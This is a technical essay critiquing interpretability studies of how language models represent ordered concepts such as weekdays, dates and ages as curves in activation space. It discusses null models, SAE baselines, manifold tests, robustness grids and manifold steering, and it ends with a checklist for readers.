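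| Shape | Dates | Durations | Historical events | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 2.94 | 1.74 | 0.60 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 0.96 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 1.96 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 0.84 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 1.87 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| Circle, distance in whole steps | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Equidistant clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
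| Winning shape, shuffled labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The winning shapes are plausible and mostly the same in models from three families, but each is only the best of the shapes tested. The circle wins for times of day with a score of 1.21, while shuffled labels score 0.99. Shuffled labels score this high because even a shapeless cloud has some distances that are about right. If the projected points form a round Gaussian cloud of the best size, with no relation to the labels, the expected stress against a circle is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, which gives a score of 1.01. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear structure for times of day at the end of the prompt, where these activations come from, although they found a clear circle at the token for the time itself.

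Sometimes the contest can't have a winner. When the question was whether a date falls in a warm or a cold month, the activations formed two groups, and all the shapes except the circle tied exactly. Any of them can place two groups at the right distance. (The circle fails because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it.)

Close scores are also a problem. In ten-fold cross-validation, the best shape usually did not differ significantly from the second to fourth best. Tiblias and colleagues then refitted everything on 500 random resamples of the data, which gave very small standard errors and a clear winner for almost every task. But these standard errors shrink as the number of resamples grows, even though the data stay the same. For dates, the two circles' scores differ by 0.06, and a standard error of 0.004 over 500 resamples means the score typically varies by about 0.09 from one resample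 to the next. The evidence for a circle over a line is much better than the evidence for one kind of circle over the other.

A semicircle fits historical events better than a line does, but this is also limited evidence for a curved structure, because items ordered along a line form an arch anyway when their similarity fades with distance.

Weekdays need a stricter version of this test. Pires and Branco's result implies that a matrix trained on the labels can put seven well-separated groups around a circle in almost any order, and that held-out prompts about the same days would fit the wrong orders too. Shuffling labels among individual activations doesn't reveal this, because it breaks up the groups. A better test keeps each day's activations together, permutes the names of the days, and compares how well the calendar order fits with how well the other 359 possible orders do. Another good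 test is to fit the map without any prompts about Thursday and check whether it still puts Thursday between Wednesday and Friday.

### Null models that keep the uninteresting structure

What it means to reject a null model depends on what the null keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among activations | The cloud of activations | Activations depend on the label |
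| Names of the days permuted | Seven separate groups | The order of the groups matters |
| Smooth random curves | The rate at which similarity fades | There is structure beyond smoothness |
| Untrained network | Architecture and prompts | Training produced the structure |
| SAE with random directions | Activations and sparsity | The learned directions matter |

Completely shuffled labels are the easiest null to reject, because any relation between labels and activations is enough, even a tiny one if there is a lot of data. A correlation of 0.05 over a million independent pairs is 50 standard deviations from zero, so Li and colleagues' 954 standard deviations are a poor measure of how strong their effect is. Smooth random curves are a harder null to reject because they already produce arches and phantom oscillations. A plain ring of weekdays would not be enough to reject a null of smooth random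 *closed* curves, which also produce rings. The ring would still be evidence that similarity wraps around the week, but not of anything more.

Sometimes the right null hypothesis is a simpler shape. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) averaged activations for each depth of nested brackets, from 0 to 10, in three models. From the middle layers on, the first principal component explained over 90% of the variance of these averages, which they interpret as a one-dimensional manifold. But in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 have nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, and depth 0 is far from the rest. An outlier and a tight cluster would also produce a dominant first component, whatever the order inside the cluster. There may still be smaller differences between depths that the cosines don't show, since Bassi and Tomar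 computed them without centring, and some SAE features did peak at particular depths. Repeating the PCA without depth 0 would resolve most of the uncertainty about whether the first component reflects an ordering by depth or just the distance between depth 0 and the rest.

Bassi and Tomar's analysis of the sizes of numbers is more convincing because it found no curve. A linear probe predicted a number's order of magnitude fairly well (R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on test data), but the average activations needed four or five components and showed no clear order, so the method doesn't find a curve every time a concept is decodable. Bassi and Tomar also caution that averages can lie near a curve when single activations don't.

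For SAEs, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built nulls by giving part of the SAE random values and not training it. They compared three versions with fully trained SAEs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature responds stay random, while thresholds and feature directions learn.
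- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE, and language models given short descriptions of its features predicted when they would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the trained SAE. However, this SAE can still learn quite a lot, because a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction lets a feature's direction turn 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to the start. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and they explained only about 60% of the variance. The frozen decoder also scored lower on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. But it matched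 the trained SAE at 0.70 in one setting when predicting a concept from a single feature. With 73,728 features to choose from, one of them may fit a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, all equally common. One type, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Reconstructing the data well is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

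For shapes found by grouping features, the frozen decoder would be a useful baseline. Its directions are random, so groups based on the angles between them can't reflect the model. Groups based on co-activation could still reflect it, because the encoder learns when each feature should be active. A transformer with random weights would be a stronger control because it has learned nothing about weekdays. A calendar ring in its activations would have to come from the prompts or the analysis. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues whose title is a reason to use this control: *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

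### Testing for a manifold

Choosing among curves assumes that the points lie near some smooth shape. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption for input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

On a shape with m dimensions, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows as r^m, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should give a straight line with slope m. On a manifold the slope shouldn't change, so Robinson and colleagues looked for significant changes in slope around every token. They also tested a weaker hypothesis, a fibre bundle, under which the slope can fall as r grows but can't rise. For example, a long narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away.

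| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

The significance threshold was 0.001. If it applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about the number of rejections in the last column, which would account for most of those observed. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, which would make the rejections much stronger evidence. The smallest p-values are hard to dismiss either way, because four GPT-2 tokens have p-values below 0.00001 and we would expect only about 0.5 by chance.

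The test has its own geometric prior. It applies only at distances too short for the shape to bend back towards itself, and Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Uneven sampling could also change the slope. If a token is in a sparse region next to a dense one, the count rises faster once r reaches the dense region, even if both regions have the same dimension.

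The results don't carry over directly to a circle of weekdays. They concern embeddings across the whole vocabulary, not the activations in later layers, and a few irregular tokens don't prevent seven others from lying near a circle. Seven averages are also too few to run the test on, and passing it would prove little, as Robinson and colleagues emphasise. The test is more useful for identifying particular points that need checking. In Pythia, for example, "1990" is one of the irregular tokens, so an analyst fitting a curve through the embeddings of years should check how the fit changes without it.

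### Varying the choices

Tiblias and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in their own analysis from 2 to 10. Scores barely changed except for the clusters. Those were the exception because at most four points can be equidistant in three dimensions. A full robustness check varies several choices together. For weekdays, a reasonable grid might have three distances (Euclidean, centred cosine, and whitening with a broad covariance), three values of k, three bandwidths, and α set to 0, ½ and 1, which makes 81 analyses per layer.

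The table shows a small part of such a grid for seven averages spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The calendar ring appears in the first two eigenvectors after the constant one if their shared eigenvalue is the lowest of those remaining. The ratio is the next eigenvalue divided by this shared one, so a higher ratio means more noise is needed to displace the ring.

| Graph | Ratio |
|---|---|
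| kNN, k = 2 | 3.25 |
| kNN, k = 4 | 1.42 |
| kNN, k = 6 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, t = 0.1 | 3.25 |
| Gaussian, t = 1 | 2.30 |
| Gaussian, t = 10 | 1.10 |

With k = 6, every day is a neighbour of every other, so the ring is no smoother than any other pattern. Whitening the averages by their own covariance also makes all the Gaussian ratios 1.00. Both settings discard the distances between days, so these failures aren't evidence against the ring. A finding should hold under every setting that keeps the relevant information, and the analyst should explain which settings discard that information.

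The grid also shows which features of a result depend on the analyst's choices. For the uneven gaps that Gupta and colleagues measured, k = 2 and k = 4 give exactly the same graphs as for equal gaps, if the averages are equally far from the centre. These graphs therefore preserve the order of the days and the link from Sunday to Monday, but not the differences between the gaps. With Gaussian affinities, the size of those differences in the plot depends on t and α. An analyst with these results could report a closed ring in calendar order, but should measure the gaps directly in the activations instead of inferring them from an eigenvector plot.

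A good report would name the setting chosen in advance, show the results for all 81 settings, and repeat the grid with the day names permuted. It shouldn't present "the ring appeared in 70 of 81 settings" as a probability, because the settings share the same data, and adding more values of k near 2 would raise the count without adding evidence.

### Steering along a curve

The model may still not use a shape that passes these tests. Researchers usually check this by disrupting the subspace that contains the shape. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the first layer and found that accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two fitted dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. As with the word grid, this shows that the model depends on the subspace, but not that the shape within it matters. Bassi and Tomar swapped the top three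 directions between activations with different labels, and in every task this reduced a probe's accuracy at least 28 times as much as swapping random directions did. This was true even for the sizes of numbers, where they had found no coherent curve.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the shape more directly by moving activations along a fitted curve. For weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, they did the following:

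1. They ran 49 prompts such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations that had the same correct answer, after reducing them by PCA to at most 64 dimensions.
2. They fitted a closed cubic spline through the seven averages. A cubic spline joins cubic curves end to end so that slope and curvature match at the joins.
3. They fitted a second closed spline to the model's outputs, which are the probabilities of the seven days and of everything else. They used the square roots of the probabilities, because straight-line distance then corresponds to the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between distributions.
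4. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the first curve, from one day's average to another's, and did the same along a straight line.
5. For each resulting output p, they computed −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where q is the nearest point on the output curve, and added up the 50 values. They call the total the energy. Low energy means that the outputs resemble those the model gives without intervention.

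They also computed distances along each curve and correlated those along one with those along the other. If the distances are proportional, the curves have the same geometry up to scale (an isometry up to scale). The table also gives the correlation when straight-line distances between activations replace distances along the activation curve.

| Concept | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, along curve | Energy, straight line |
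|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from each value to the next, whereas steering along a straight line made it jump between values that are not neighbours and sometimes moved it to unrelated words. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post about the same experiments, argues that the match is striking because the two geometries "need not align at all".

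### How much the spline guarantees

Distances along the two curves needn't correlate, but the method makes a high correlation likely. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues put the averages in their known order before fitting splines. Suppose each of the 91 ages had an unrelated random vector, and the model gave nearly all its probability to the correct age. Joining the ages in numerical order would give steps of nearly equal length in both spaces, so distances along both curves would grow with the difference in age and correlate almost perfectly. Even if the step lengths varied independently by 30% in each space, the correlation would be about 0.99. Straight-line distances between random vectors are all nearly equal, so their correlation would be close to zero. A contrast as large as the one between 0.999 and 0.36 could therefore appear without any meaningful curve. Comparing straight-line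 distances in both spaces, with no splines, would be a fairer test.

For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues took the order from the angles of the averages in the first two principal components. This is better because the calendar order might not have appeared. But they still chose a closed spline, so the fit can't show that the week is a loop.

The steering comparison has a similar weakness. An activation set to Tuesday's average should make the model answer "Tuesday", so a curve through the averages in calendar order will produce the days in that order, and a curve through them in a scrambled order should produce the scrambled order. The straight line from Monday to Friday misses the averages in between, but low energy is defined by an output curve that passes through the corresponding outputs. Comparing the spline with straight segments from each average to the next would test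 whether its bends matter, and fitting splines through a scrambled order in both activation and output space would test whether calendar order matters.

Steering along the curve also changes only the PCA components and leaves the rest of the activation as it was, while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation. Some of the unrelated words might come from that difference. The gap for weekdays is also smaller than it looks from the ratio. Averaged over 50 points, the energy is 0.007 along the curve and 0.019 along the line, and at 0.019 the overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is still 0.98, where 1 means identical distributions. The difference for ages is substantial, with averages of 0.10 and 0.27, or overlaps of about 0.90 and 0.76.

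Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence by running the experiment in reverse. They chose target outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from the straight line and without using the activation spline. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path and the straight line for 42%. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. The search could have found quite different activations with the same outputs, although it was confined to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. The activations also came from layer 28 of 32, which is late enough that they may contain little more than the finished answer, and in an early layer Gupta and colleagues saw the output change in jumps.

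Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment on a small video model of a car in a valley is circular in the sense of the previous section. They computed the "output" distribution over positions from the distances between an activation and points on the fitted activation curve, so the correlation of 0.996 between the two curves is largely a result of the method. The video frames are independent evidence for the curve. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the activation followed the curve, but became blurred when the activation followed the straight line.

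### A checklist for readers

1. Which other shapes did the researchers fit, and did the winner also predict values left out of the fit?
2. Does the null model keep the groups and the smoothness, or does it destroy everything at once?
3. Do one or two unusual points produce the shape?
4. Which settings did they fix before seeing the result, and what happened at the others?
5. Did the order of the points, or the closing of the loop, come from the labels?
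6. Did they compare steering along the curve with another path through the same averages?
7. Did they measure behaviour from the model's outputs, without using the fitted curve?
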